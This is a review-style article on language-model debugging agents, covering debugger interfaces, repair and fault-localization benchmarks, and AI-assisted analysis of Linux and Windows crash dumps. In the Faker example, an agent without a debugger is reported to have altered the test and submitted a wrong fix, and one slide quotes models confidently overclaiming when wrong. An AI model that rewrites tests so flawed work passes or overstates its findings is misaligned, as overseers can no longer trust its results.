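In *Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis*, Xiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 3.7 a plain Pdb session and asked it to fix real bugs in Python projects. The agent tried the debugger on 191 tasks and used `next`, which runs one line, an average of 10.1 times per task. It abandoned the debugging attempt in 53% of those tasks. In one case, it exchanged 29 messages with Pdb without clear progress, then gave up and wrote a separate script to examine the problem.

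Long output is another problem, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its context window, and a single command that prints raw memory can fill much of it. The model may miss the useful line among thousands of others, or the harness may have to cut earlier findings to make room. Sun and colleagues let the model write a short Python script that processes the debugger's output before the model reads it. The script might follow a linked list through memory or count the damaged heap blocks, and return only the result.

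### A layer that keeps track of the session

The commands that make sense also depend on the state of the debugger session. After a Python program crashes, Pdb can enter a mode for examining it. Variables are still readable, but the program can't continue, so setting a breakpoint is useless until it restarts. A person sees this on the screen, but a model has to infer it from the earlier text. If the model gets the state wrong, each further command can make the mistake worse.

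In InspectCoder, a layer named InspectWare tracks which of five states the debugging session is in, including paused, crashed and finished, and rejects commands that don't fit the current state. Before each turn, it gives the model the current stack trace and the active breakpoints. It also shortens the output and removes each breakpoint once the program has reached it. The model has only four actions: set a breakpoint, continue or restart the program, run some Python code at the current pause, and propose a repair.

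Wang and colleagues tested the system on 607 faulty Python programs written by Alibaba's model Qwen2.5-Max, which then tried to repair them. The model fixed 67.9% of the programs with InspectWare and 25.7% when it had to use Pdb directly. In a third version, the model had no debugger, and a language model made up the output that a debugger might have printed. That version fixed 58.9%, more than twice the share fixed using Pdb directly.

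The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain. The paper's results table gives a gap of 42 percentage points, but its text gives an improvement of 5.44 points. The comparison also removes the state tracking and the output filter together, so it can't show which mattered more. The ranking was the same on 151 harder competition problems, with 12.6% fixed using the layer, 8.0% with the imaginary debugger and 4.1% with direct use of Pdb.

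GDB normally runs a program only forward, so an agent that steps past the important moment has to restart it. To avoid this, DebugHarness includes rr, a recorder similar to WinDbg's Time Travel Debugging. The agent can use rr to run backward from the crash and find the write that corrupted a value.

### Showing the model a whole function call

In Xiang and colleagues' Agent-centric Debugging Interface (ADI), one command returns the record of a whole function call instead of a single line. The record contains the call's arguments, its return value or error, the calling function, and every statement that ran, in order, with the variables each one changed. For a long loop, it includes only the first and last passes.

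ADI first runs the program once and records only the sequence of function calls. It then runs the program again to make a detailed record of whichever call the model is examining. A session consists of a set of breakpoints *B*, the sequence of calls *T* and the position *i* of the current call in *T*. The command `continue` moves *i* to the next call that matches a breakpoint in *B*, and `prev` moves it back to the previous match, which is easy because the sequence is already recorded. Other commands move to a function's caller or to a function it calls, show three levels of the calls below the current one, or run an extra statement at a chosen line.

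One example is a bug in Astropy, a Python library for astronomers. It is the same bug that the plain Pdb session got stuck on. A function gave wrong results for nested models without crashing. The overview of calls shows correct data going into a helper function, `_cstack`, and a wrong matrix coming out. A breakpoint limited to calls with that kind of input brings up the right record, which shows a line that fills part of the matrix with ones instead of copying the values from another array. The developers' own fix corrected the same mistake.

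The main test used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from Python projects. The table compares agents that differ only in their debugger.

| Model | Plain Pdb: bugs fixed | Cost per task | ADI: bugs fixed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 55.8% | $1.62 | 63.8% | $1.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 45.0% | $0.89 | 51.2% | $0.58 |
| GPT-4o | 31.2% | $1.09 | 36.2% | $0.93 |
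| Qwen3 32B | 28.4% | not given | 31.4% | not given |

Every model fixed more bugs with ADI, and at a lower cost wherever the researchers reported one. They also added ADI to two existing agents, which then fixed 6.2% to 18.5% more bugs. The stronger models used ADI more often, with Claude Sonnet 3.7 issuing its commands in 71% of tasks and Qwen3 in 28%. All of these models are now old, and newer ones may handle plain Pdb better.

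ADI would need changes for low-level work. It currently works only for Python, and Xiang and colleagues expect it to help less with memory leaks and with bugs that depend on the timing of several threads. It also has to run the program about five times per task, which takes only seconds for a small script but doesn't help with a crash that happened once on a customer's machine. Finally, ADI records changes to a function's variables, so in C it could miss a stray write that changes memory outside those variables.

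## Whether debugger access improves the answer

A better interface helps a model that has a debugger, but whether the model needs one depends heavily on what else it can do. A model that can only read and edit code may gain a lot from any way to inspect the running program, while one that can already run its own scripts often gains little from Pdb.

### Pdb as the only way to look inside

In March 2025 *debug-gym* compared three simple agents. The first could open files, edit them and run the tests. The second also had Pdb. The third received Pdb only after its fifth edit, because early edits had fixed many bugs and the last few almost none. Each agent had at most 50 steps and ten edits per bug. The table gives the share of bugs fixed, averaged over three runs, in SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real bug reports from Python projects.

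| Model | No debugger | Pdb from the start | Pdb after five edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.1% | 17.2% | 23.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.4% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| o3-mini | 8.5% | 22.1% | 19.8% |
| o1-preview | 10.7% | 30.2% | 30.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.2% | 48.4% | 52.1% |

Having Pdb from the start raised the repair rates of o3-mini, o1-preview and Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 11 to 20 points, which is much too large a gain to be chance. These are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Repair rates fell for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but GPT-4o's loss of 1.9 points could be chance because it is smaller than the usual variation between its runs.

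Without a debugger, the reasoning models o3-mini and o1-preview did worse than GPT-4o, which is odd because o3-mini solved 95.2% of a set of 133 short programming exercises and GPT-4o solved 76.4%. The agent without a debugger seems to have held the reasoning models back. It could run the tests but not its own code, so to see a variable's value it had to use one of its ten edits to add a print statement. Part of the gain credited to Pdb may therefore come from being able to run its own code.

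In one of the developers' small hand-made test programs, for example, a shopping cart applied discounts wrongly, and its test also required a total of 10.225 to round to 10.23. GPT-4o and Llama found the discount mistake but failed on the rounding. In one run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran `p round(10.225, 2)` in Pdb, and when the result didn't match the test, it switched to another rounding method. It used the debugger only to evaluate an expression, which a one-line script could have done as well.

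The *debug-gym* announcement reports that even with debugging tools, the agent rarely fixed more than half of the bugs. It attributes this to a shortage of recorded debugging sessions in models' training data.

### Adding a debugger to an agent with a shell

Most coding agents now have a shell, which lets them run any command or script. Magnuson and colleagues tested what a debugger adds for these agents, using the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and two open-weight models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. They ran each agent three times on each task.

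An agent with a shell fixed 56.7% of the bugs with either Nemotron or GPT-OSS. An agent with Pdb and a limited script runner for setup, but no shell, fixed 49.6% with Nemotron and 40.3% with GPT-OSS, and GPT-OSS used about twice as many tokens per solved bug. Agents with both the shell and Pdb fixed 58.1% and 57.9%, less than 1.5 percentage points more than with the shell alone.

A weaker tool can still be worth having if it solves different bugs. Single runs gave that impression, since each agent fixed some bugs that the other missed. But an agent also fixes different bugs each time it runs, so Magnuson and colleagues estimated how often a pair of runs would include at least one success. If the shell agent solved a task in *a* of its three runs and the Pdb agent in *b*, the estimate for one run of each is

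1 − (3 − *a*)(3 − *b*) / 9.

With *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, this is 7/9. Averaged over all the tasks, one run of each agent reached 60.3% with Nemotron and 60.0% with GPT-OSS. Two runs of the shell agent reached 62.7% and 64.7% respectively, so the Pdb agent's apparent advantage on some tasks was mostly due to chance.

In an earlier pilot with one run per task, Nemotron did better with Pdb (57.0%) than with the shell (55.6%). Much of the research on debugging agents relies on gaps of a few points between single runs, which are weak evidence. The finding against Pdb is also limited in two ways. Both models had probably been trained far more on shells than on debuggers, and only 22 of the 500 fixes touched three or more files, so the test could hardly show whether a debugger helps with complicated bugs.

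Garg and Huang saw much the same when they added debugging tools to an agent that already had a shell and gave it 186 Java bugs. GPT-5 went from fixing 60.2% of the bugs to 60.8% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 71.0% to 70.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 75.7% to 64.5%. The main agent called one of the debugging tools in only 17 tasks (9%). It fixed 14 of those 17 bugs, compared with 11 without the debugger. The difference is suggestive, but the sample is very small.

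Two changes made the debugger useful. Garg and Huang moved it to a second agent, which the main agent could query for details such as the value of a variable at a certain line. They also blocked all edits until the main agent had made at least one query. With both changes, GPT-5 fixed 73.1% of the bugs, Haiku 82.3% and Sonnet 85.5%. Without the block on edits, the rates were 64.0%, 76.1% and 78.0%.

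A bug in Faker, a Python library that generates made-up data, shows what the debugging agent can contribute. A user asked for a random date up to a week ago and got an error. The agent without a debugger repeatedly added print statements, then changed the test and submitted a wrong fix. The debugging agent set a breakpoint and saw that a function meant to return the current time was returning 1 January 1970.

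The block on edits makes it harder to tell what helped, because it forced the model to investigate before changing anything. That might be useful with any tool, and Garg and Huang didn't test a version that required a print script instead. Adding the second agent and the block also raised GPT-5's token use from about 347,000 to about 995,000 per bug. Sonnet's total rose by only about an eighth, because its main agent then needed fewer tokens.

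### 610 planted faults

These studies all measured repair, which combines finding a fault with writing a good fix. In October 2026, Daxerer and colleagues measured fault localization alone, with newer models.

The faulty programs were short Python solutions to LeetCode exercises, each with one mistake planted by changing a single expression. The change could make a number off by one, use the wrong operator or variable, alter a logical condition, or make the function return a constant. Only faults that made at least one test fail were kept, which left 610 faulty versions of 144 programs.

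Models may have been trained on these exercises, so the researchers also rewrote each faulty program in five ways that preserved its behavior. The first renamed the variables. The second wrote constants in a roundabout form, such as `7 - 7` for 0, and split statements over several lines. The third restructured loops and wrapped conditions in double negations. The fourth added useless code and misleading comments, and the fifth combined these changes. Each rewritten program had to fail the same test as before, and restoring the original expression had to make it pass. This produced 3,022 rewritten programs.

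The models were OpenAI's Sol 6.1 and Luna 6, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 in a version small enough for the researchers to run themselves. Each had to name the one line most likely to be wrong, in three settings:

- With no tools, the model had only the exercise's description and the code.
- With optional tools, it could also use an interactive debugger and run probes. A probe is a short script that runs the program on chosen inputs and prints the result, without stepping through it.
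- With encouraged tools, it had the same tools and a two-sentence instruction to gather evidence from the running program before deciding.

Two runs for every combination of program, model and setting came to 65,376 runs. The table covers the rewritten programs.

| Model and setting | Faults found | Tokens per run | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna 6, no tools | 96.7% | 2,000 | 7.5 |
| Luna 6, optional | 98.2% | 3,300 | 6.4 |
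| Luna 6, encouraged | 98.8% | 55,000 | 47.0 |
| Qwen 3.8, no tools | 97.9% | 5,000 | 66.4 |
| Qwen 3.8, optional | 99.1% | 38,300 | 245.0 |
| Qwen 3.8, encouraged | 99.2% | 73,500 | 350.4 |
| Sol 6.1, no tools | 99.9% | 1,700 | 5.2 |
| Sol 6.1, optional | 99.9% | 4,900 | 15.0 |
| Sol 6.1, encouraged | 99.9% | 32,200 | 39.9 |

The models had little room to improve on the original programs, where they found 98.2% to 99.9% of the faults without tools. On the rewritten programs, encouraging debugger use removed 63% of Luna 6's remaining errors and 61% of Qwen 3.8's, but so few errors remained that the gains were only 2.1 and 1.3 percentage points. Sol 6.1 did not improve.

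Encouraging the models to use the debugger multiplied token use by 14.7 to 27.0 and time by 5.3 to 7.7 across the three models. The price rose by a smaller factor, 3.4 to 5.0, because repeated text is discounted. Each additional fault found cost about 6 cents with Luna 6 and about $1.40 with Qwen 3.8. A stronger model was often the better purchase, since Sol 6.1 without tools was faster and more accurate than the other two with a debugger, though Luna 6 with a debugger still cost less than half as much per run as Sol 6.1 without one.

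### Blaming the double negation

Renaming variables and adding useless code barely affected accuracy, even where the program became five times as long. Accuracy fell mainly under the two recipes that restructured loops and added double negations. Without tools, Luna 6's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 96.1% under one recipe and 94.4% under the other, and Qwen 3.8's fell from 98.8% to 96.4% and 96.7%.

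When a model missed a fault in a rewritten program that it had found in the original, it usually blamed a doubly negated condition instead. Luna 6 did this 71.4% of the time and Qwen 3.8 did so 68.2% of the time, although such conditions made up less than 8% of the lines. The mistake is understandable, because the prompt told the model to expect exactly one planted bug, and `not (not x > 0)` looks planted. Running the program shows that the condition works correctly, which probably explains why tools closed nearly the whole gap between original and rewritten programs.

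Because a rewrite often spread the faulty statement over several lines, the researchers accepted any of those lines as correct. They also checked that the models weren't guessing. Of 135 answers that named a different line of the right statement, 133 came with an explanation that identified the planted fault.

### Probes instead of stepping

When the tools were optional, the models used the interactive debugger in only 0.2% to 6.2% of runs on rewritten programs. Sol 6.1 ran probes without the debugger in 98.4% of its runs, and Qwen 3.8 did so in 93.6%. Luna 6 used no tool in 87.9% of its runs. When instructed to gather evidence, Luna 6 and Sol 6.1 used the debugger in every run, averaging 12.5 and 8.4 debugger actions respectively. Qwen 3.8 still used only probes in 58.1% of its runs.

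The extra stepping barely improved accuracy. Encouraging debugger use instead of leaving it optional raised accuracy by 0.6 points for Luna 6 and made practically no difference for the other two models.

One of the planted faults shows why a probe is often enough. The exercise asks for the largest profit from buying a share and selling it later, and the faulty program adds the lowest price so far instead of subtracting it. Given the prices 7, 1 and 5, it returns infinity instead of 4, because the lowest price starts out as infinity. One probe reveals this, and in a program of about ten lines the model can then find the faulty line by reading. Stepping to that line in a debugger takes several calls to the model and shows the same infinity.

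The probes may not have produced the whole gain from optional tools. In a rough breakdown the researchers made afterwards, nearly half of Luna 6's improvement came from runs in which it used no tool. Evidence from the running program can't explain that part, which may be due to chance or the longer prompt. The experiment had no setting with probes alone, so it can't separate the effect of running a program from that of stepping through it. The encouraged setting also adds an instruction and many more model calls, either of which might help.

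The high scores come from conditions that favor finding bugs by reading the code. The original solutions were short, typically 8 to 19 lines depending on difficulty. Each program came with an exact description of what it should do, the model knew it contained one mistake, and the program could be rerun at will. A project with thousands of files and a vague bug report has none of these advantages, except that it can sometimes be rerun. These conditions also explain why the strongest model gained the least here, although strong models gained the most in *debug-gym*. A debugger can help only with bugs that the model would otherwise miss, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet missed more than 60% of the bugs in *debug-gym* without one.

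### Memory errors in C and C++

The case for a debugger is strongest for bugs that are hard to find by reading the code, such as a write that corrupts memory long before the crash. DebugHarness, which Sun and colleagues presented in April 2026, repairs such bugs in C and C++ programs, starting from a sanitizer report and an input that reproduces the crash.

DebugHarness first identifies the type of error in the report and adds advice for it to the model's instructions. For a stack buffer overflow, the advice is to run backward in rr and find how an index or a length grew too large. The instructions also require the model to state a hypothesis about the cause and test it before proposing a change. The model can look up code, use GDB and rr, and examine the heap with pwndbg, an extension for GDB. When it proposes a patch, DebugHarness rebuilds the program, runs the crashing input and the project's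 tests, and returns any failures to the model for another attempt.

One example is a crash in mruby, a small Ruby interpreter that caches recently used methods. When a program removed a method, a function in `class.c` failed to clear the method's entry from the cache. A later call used the stale entry and crashed in `vm.c`. As in the ext4 crash, the faulty function was missing from the stack trace. An agent that could only read code got no further than the crash site. DebugHarness examined the method being called and recognized that it came from the cache. It then traced the stale entry to its origin with watchpoints, which stop a program when a chosen piece of memory changes.

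Sun and colleagues tested the system on 200 security bugs from 29 open-source projects. It patched 89.5% of them with DeepSeek-V3.2, 92.5% with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and 94.5% with the open-weight model GLM-5, at an average cost of 9 to 64 cents per bug. A patch counted as a success if it passed the benchmark's automatic check, so some may not correctly fix the bug.

They also removed parts of the system to measure the debugger's contribution, using DeepSeek-V3.2.

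| Version | Bugs patched, of 200 |
|---|---|
| GDB, rr and pwndbg | 179 (89.5%) |
| GDB only | 164 (82.0%) |
| No debugger | 154 (77.0%) |

The model solved 25 more bugs with the full set of tools, a statistically significant difference. With GDB alone it solved only ten more, which was not significant in the test Sun and colleagues used. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from replay and the heap display, but the experiment removed those two together, so it doesn't show which mattered more. Each version has only one reported result, and Magnuson and colleagues' experience with single runs is a reason for some caution, but a gap of 12.5 points is much larger than the variation they saw.

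The debugger helped most with null pointers, where the success rate was 90.8% with the full system and 70.8% with a reduced version. For use of freed memory, the rates were 86.7% and 70.6%. A sanitizer report already gives the crash site for a null pointer, but the model still has to find out where the null came from, as in `print_label`. The debugger did not help with overflows on the stack, and Sun and colleagues suggest that the sanitizer report alone is often enough there.

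Debugger access sometimes made the results worse. The version without a debugger fixed five bugs that both other versions missed, mostly in programs where the compiler had optimized the code. Optimization reorders and merges instructions, so a debugger may report the wrong source line or be unable to show a variable. A model that relies on this output can misdiagnose a bug that it would have diagnosed correctly by reading the code.

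The comparison with other repair systems is weaker evidence that the debugger helps. The best of them, VulnResolver, patched 67.5% with the same model, but that figure comes from an earlier paper and covers only 80 of the 200 bugs. DebugHarness patched 77.0% even without a debugger, so some of its lead probably comes from its instructions or from an easier mix of bugs.

Using the debugging tools took 11% of the total repair time on average, and repairs took about the same number of steps with and without them. This is a much smaller burden than in Daxerer and colleagues' experiment, probably because a hard memory error takes many steps to repair anyway. The 11% excludes the time the model spends reading the debugger's output.

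Sun and colleagues didn't test a version that could run probes but not a debugger, so we don't yet know how much of the gain probes alone would have provided. A probe prints only what its author thought to print, so it may miss a stray write that a backward search with rr would find. But rr has to record the crash as it happens. If nobody can reproduce a failure, the model can neither run a probe nor replay the crash, and usually has only a memory dump.

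## Reading memory state in crash dumps

*Today I will... debug a production crash* (Powell, 2026) gives the usual reason for working from a dump, which is that reproducing a production failure may require the same kind of machine under the same traffic. An analyst who has only the dump can test a hypothesis only by working out what else would have to be true in memory if it were right, and checking.

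### From the failing thread to the bad data

The first step is to choose a thread. The Software Diagnostics and Observability Institute's *Diagnostic Analysis Patterns as MCP Tools for Agentic Diagnostics* describes an imagined dump in which 18 threads wait in the same place and one other thread has raised an exception. The analyst groups the similar stacks, sets them aside and examines the thread with the exception. That exception seems to follow from an earlier one, so the analyst examines the objects the thread used before the first exception, checks their pointers, and looks for damage in the heap's own bookkeeping. The article distinguishes access from analysis, and a model connected to a debugger can carry out each of these steps without knowing which should come next.

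Cloudflare reported a crash to the Linux kernel's developers in March 2026, and real numbers from it are available. Linux keeps recently used file data in memory, in what is called the page cache, and divides each file into numbered pages of 4,096 bytes. It can store neighboring pages as one unit, called a folio, and split the folio later.

*Fix for large folio split race in page cache* (Arges, 2026) includes a crash record for a thread of `journalctl`, a program that reads system logs. The stack trace starts with a page fault, which happens when a program touches a page that isn't yet connected to its memory, and ends in `filemap_fault`, where the kernel stopped itself. The log labels the failure "invalid opcode" because the kernel deliberately executes an instruction that the processor rejects when one of its internal checks fails. The label doesn't mean that the code was damaged. The failed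 check required the folio found in the cache to contain the page that the kernel needed.

The RBP register holds 0x737b, the number of the wanted page. Two of `journalctl`'s own registers confirm this, as they contain 0x737b048, evidently a byte position in the log file. Dividing that by the page size, 0x1000, and rounding down gives 0x737b.

After the registers, the record prints the folio's description as eight 8-byte values. The fourth is the address of the file's cache and matches the register RBX, so the folio came from the right file. The fifth is the folio's own page number, 0x737a. The flag that marks a multi-page folio is not set, so the folio holds only that page. The kernel had asked for page 0x737b but received the page before it.

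The bytes show that the cache returned the wrong page but not how the page got there, because the code responsible had already finished and its frames were gone from the stack.

### An agent at the crash prompt

Cloudflare builds its own kernels and runs many versions at once, so its engineers see crashes regularly. In *Automating Linux Kernel Crash Analysis with LLMs*, a talk at Open Source Summit North America, Arges (2026) reports a million logged events a month, which tracking software merges into 80 issues. The team handling them is very small and has a backlog of 60 bugs. When a machine halts, an engineer opens its vmcore with `crash`, a debugger for kernel dumps built around GDB. The engineer reads the trace, follows pointers through memory, searches the kernel mailing lists for an existing fix and tries to write a reproducer, a small program that triggers the same crash.

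In its first attempt to automate this, the team gave a coding agent a terminal connection to `crash` and let it type commands. The team also gave the agent instruction files about Linux development, known as skills, and had it write new ones from what it learned. The agent found a real bug and proposed a patch almost identical to one that had just appeared on the kernel's mailing lists. The similarity is good evidence that the agent had understood the bug, but the patch was redundant. Arges concluded that the agent should search the mailing lists before proposing anything, and that the method lacked a way to reproduce and test the agent's findings.

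The second attempt moved control from the model to a Python program, which ran a fixed sequence: read in the crash, analyze it, form a hypothesis, write a reproducer, run it, judge the result, and refine. The program called the model only for individual steps. A tracer built on BPF, a Linux facility for running small programs inside the kernel, recorded whether the reproducer had reached the suspected code, since a faulty reproducer can crash the kernel somewhere else. The runs were systematic and gave the model real output to learn from, but they were slow and sometimes got stuck, and Arges wanted people to guide them more.

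The team has since combined the pieces into a project called kdoc. An agent works with shared skills, reproducers and a local copy of the mailing lists, while a person guides the work from stage to stage.

### A race in the page cache

The first of the talk's two cases was a `journalctl` crash. The agent analyzed the vmcore and concluded that the crash came from a race in which one thread looks up a folio while another is splitting it. It supported this with register values, the contents of structures and the state of memory. The race was hard to reproduce, and the team had to modify the kernel to make the critical moment last longer.

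The description of the *mm/filemap* patch (Arges, 2026) was more careful than the slides and called the race "plausible" based on reading the code. The patch made `filemap_fault` look up the folio again, instead of halting the kernel, when the folio didn't contain the wanted page.

Wilcox (2026) replied in the same *mm/filemap* discussion that an earlier function was already supposed to prevent this, and that if the patch worked, "we need to understand why it works". Wilcox considered two ways a split could happen, found that the existing check should catch both, and wondered whether the cause was the order in which processors see each other's writes. Another kernel developer, Kiryl Shutsemau, objected that the change "doesn't fix anything, but hides the problem". Wilcox added that the retry might loop forever if the cache's index were permanently damaged.

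Arges shared the worry about a hang. The crash happened about once a day across a sample of 128 machines, which was often enough to test a patch in production. The patch ran on some of Cloudflare's machines from March 11, and by March 23 Arges had found no related lockups. This was weaker evidence than it looks because the patch had removed the check that reported the problem, so, as Arges pointed out, the old crash message could no longer appear.

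On March 30, Shutsemau (2026), also in *mm/filemap*, asked whether a recent change to the folio-splitting code was relevant. Yan (2026), in *mm/huge_memory*, had posted a patch with the same title on March 2, three days before Cloudflare's. Yan explained that during a split, some new folios could briefly appear at the wrong positions in the cache's index. A thread that picked one up at that moment would receive data from the wrong part of the file. This is consistent with a kernel asking for page 0x737b and getting 0x737a. Arges states in the slides only that another fix eventually addressed the issue, but that fix was probably Yan's.

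The agent was right about which two operations collided, but the patch changed the lookup, where the crash appeared, and the flaw was probably in the split. This is a subtler form of mistaking the crash site for the root cause. The mistake was easy to make because the dump recorded the lookup in detail and contained no trace of the split.

In September 2025, in *kernel BUG in filemap_fault (2)*, a developer discussing a crash at the same check in an automated test had already considered a race with a folio split plausible. The agent might have found this hypothesis if it had searched the mailing lists before opening the vmcore.

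### Two bugs where people saw one

In Cloudflare's second case, KASAN (the kernel's version of AddressSanitizer) reported illegal reads in `symbol_string`, a function that turns an address into a readable name. The engineers initially saw one bug, but the agent identified two.

This kind of confusion is common at Cloudflare because its tracking software groups crashes by stack trace. Traces vary between kernel versions, so the software can list one bug under several headings or group two bugs with similar traces together. To tell them apart, an engineer has to compare the memory behind each report, following the same chain of pointers and drawing the same diagrams of stack frames many times. The agent took over this work. Automated analysis of a large number of reports also helped the team find bad values in a module-name field connected with BPF programs, and the team used that lead to build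 a working reproducer. The fix was to adapt existing patches to Cloudflare's kernel version.

Arges says agents help most with the tedious tasks of analyzing vmcores, following pointers, spotting duplicates and searching for earlier fixes. The talk does not include a count of correctly diagnosed crashes or hours saved, and the team chose which two cases to present. The agent shortened the search in both cases but did not produce a new fix in either.

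### "This is the smoking gun"

One slide lists phrases that the models used when they were wrong, including "This is the smoking gun" and "Now I have the complete picture." Arges advises engineers to treat each such claim as a hypothesis and insist on proof through testing.

Dump analysis is especially prone to this because many explanations can fit one frozen state, and nothing in the file will rule out an explanation that happens to fit the bytes the model read. The `journalctl` record was compatible with a bad split, a faulty lookup, a damaged index and a problem with the order of writes, and an experienced kernel developer could not choose among them by reasoning alone. A model that picks one of the four from the same record may be right, but its confidence is not evidence. A reproducer provides evidence if it reaches the suspected code, so the team attached the tracer to check that it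 did.

The agents also returned to hypotheses that the team had already ruled out. The team fixed this by listing those hypotheses where the agents would read them. When a model got stuck, the team tried a different one. It also had agents turn repeated tasks into scripts, which saves tokens and does the task the same way each time.

The team has to maintain and prune the skill files because they go out of date as kernels and tools change and take up room in the context window.

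### A printer driver and a deadlock

*A real customer support case, solved with the help of AI!* describes a much simpler Windows case. A customer's print service kept crashing, and the event log named only `splwow64.exe`, a Windows process that helps 32-bit programs print on a 64-bit system. The consultant had the customer capture a dump at the next crash, then gave it to GPT-4.1 through GitHub Copilot. In four prompts, the consultant asked the model to find the file, analyze it, give details of the printer driver and give the driver's date. The answers took about 45 seconds in total and pointed to a Konica Minolta driver from April 2021.

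The 45 seconds exclude the wait for another crash and the preparation, which the consultant calls "not exactly easy". The consultant credits earlier training in dump analysis with Vostokov for the right prompts. The post doesn't report whether the crashes stopped. One of its recommendations, to switch to a 64-bit driver, may have been pointless, since `splwow64.exe` exists to let 32-bit programs use 64-bit drivers. Still, a crash inside a third-party driver is a good case for this method, because the customer only needs to know which driver to replace, not which line in it failed.

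A hung program has no failing thread for an analyst to start from. In Powell's demonstration, a C# program starts 100 tasks that each sleep for ten seconds, and a watcher saves a dump when a small test task waits more than three seconds to start. Nothing in that dump is broken, so the analyst has to notice that the threads are all doing the same thing.

When the kernel hangs, the cause is often a deadlock, in which each processor waits for a lock that another one holds. Zou, in *Conquer Linux Crash Dumps with AI-powered Diagnosis*, describes how Alibaba Cloud diagnoses these cases. An ordinary algorithm reads the locks from the vmcore through drgn, a programmable debugger, and builds a graph of which processors are waiting for which others. If the algorithm finds a loop in the graph, the language model explains it and ranks possible patches. In the one case Zou reports, three processors were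 waiting for each other. The report was ready within five minutes, and its top recommendation was the patch that fixed the problem. This is a company's account of its own product and includes no success rate.

Red Hat's approach is more open-ended. *Talk to Your Crash Dumps* (Costa, 2026) proposes a live demonstration for the Linux Plumbers Conference in October, in which a model chooses which drgn tools to use to investigate a vmcore from a customer's stalled machine. The abstract gives no results.

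### How a reader misreads a real value

Misreading state differs from hallucinating a command in that the debugger runs the model's command and prints correct output, but the model misinterprets it. The most important sources of misreading in dumps are byte order, wrong structure layouts or symbols, leftover stack data, variables that the compiler has optimized away, and missing memory.

The cases in this and the earlier sections show a language model struggling with only two of these traps. GPT-4 misread WinDbg's label `unknown_function`, which only stood for a missing name. DebugHarness missed a few bugs in optimized programs only when it had a debugger, though it wasn't working from dumps. The other three are known traps for people. The catalogue of analysis patterns in the Software Diagnostics and Observability Institute's *Neurolinguistic and Neurosymbolic Approaches to Memory Dump Analysis*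 has had entries for incorrect stack traces, optimized code, missing symbols and inconsistent dumps since 2006 and 2007. Models probably fall into the same traps, but nobody seems to have measured how often.

**Byte order.** Most desktop and server processors are little-endian, which means that they store the least significant byte of a number first. Take an invented example. A debugger prints eight bytes of memory, in order of address, as `78 56 34 12 00 00 00 00`, and they hold a pointer. The value of bytes *b*₀ to *b*₇ on a little-endian machine is

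*b*₀ + 256 *b*₁ + 256² *b*₂ + ... + 256⁷ *b*₇,

which here gives 0x12345678. A reader who ignores byte order and copies the bytes from left to right gets 0x7856341200000000. On an ordinary 64-bit PC this isn't even a valid address, so the reader would probably report a corrupted pointer and go looking for the code that overwrote it. The pointer was fine.

Printing the memory as one 8-byte number instead of eight separate bytes avoids the problem, because the debugger then reorders the bytes. Printing it as 4-byte numbers still leaves the two halves in the wrong order. The same memory would print as `12345678 00000000`, and joining the halves in that order gives another wrong address.

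People also make the mistake of reversing single hexadecimal digits instead of bytes. *Predicting SSH keys in Open SSH Memory dumps* (2024) calls byte order crucial for interpreting memory and correctly converts a sample address to about 550 billion. But the general formula printed beside it, read literally, reverses the digits and would give about 37 billion.

**Wrong layouts and symbols.** Suppose a new version of the customer program from the first section adds an 8-byte field near the start of the customer record, which moves the address field from offset 0x18 to 0x20. A reader using the old layout still looks for the address at 0x18 and finds another field's value there, with no error message.

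In *An Explainable Memory Forensics Approach for Malware Analysis*, Sanna, Maiorca and Giacinto (2026) met this problem on Android, where even small changes to the kernel's settings move fields. They used Volatility, a program that reconstructs processes and other objects from a copy of memory, and generated its layout file from the exact kernel they were running. For Windows, Volatility finds the right symbols automatically. Alibaba Cloud's service likewise fetches symbols for some Linux distributions and asks users of other distributions for a link to the symbols.

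**Leftover stack data.** When a function returns, its data stays on the stack until something overwrites it, so a scan of the stack also finds the addresses of calls that ended long ago. Linux prints a question mark before an entry it found on the stack but couldn't confirm as part of the chain of calls. The `journalctl` trace has three of these, including `anon_pipe_write`, which writes to a pipe. That function plays no part in a page fault on a log file, so a model that ignored the question mark could wrongly base its explanation on a pipe.

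In Software Diagnostics and Observability Institute's *Crash Dump Analysis Patterns (Part 300)* (2025), Vostokov scans the 28-kilobyte raw stack that a Windows processor uses for postponed driver work and finds well over a hundred names from the graphics, Wi-Fi and firewall code. These leftovers can hint at what the machine was doing earlier, but they are not a list of active calls, and some aren't calls at all. For example, `RtlCompressBufferProcs` appears repeatedly with no offset, so the address is its first byte. A return address points just past a call instruction and would normally fall somewhere inside a function.

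A compiler keeps a variable in a register only as long as the code needs it, then reuses the register. In the Cloudflare record, an instruction just before the failure copies R8 to RDI to pass a folio's address to a function that prints the folio. The register list shows R8 as 0, but the printing function ran before the kernel recorded the registers, and Linux's calling rules allow a function to overwrite R8. A reader who decoded the instruction correctly and then looked up R8 would wrongly conclude that the kernel had a null pointer. The folio's contents are printed a few lines above, so the pointer was not null.

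**Partial dumps.** A crash dump may leave out some memory pages, and an analyst who follows a pointer into a missing page may mistake a valid pointer for a bad one. The sample vmcore in Arges's slides, from a machine with 384 gigabytes of memory, is marked "[PARTIAL DUMP]" in its header. With the default settings that Rocky Linux describes, a dump of the `journalctl` crash would probably contain the kernel's description of the cached pages but not the text of the log file.

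The same header gives the date as 1 January 1970, which is how Linux prints a time of zero, and the kernel's build date as 2010, although the kernel's name includes a 2026 version number. Cloudflare may have deliberately blanked the first date and set the build date to a fixed value. A model asked what was unusual about the machine could easily conclude from these dates that its clock was broken.

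### What tests of models cover

No public benchmark appears to test language models on real crash dumps. In the closest large test, Wang and colleagues used real kernel crashes but no vmcores. There also seems to be no test of models on raw memory, with questions about byte order, pointer arithmetic or structure layouts.

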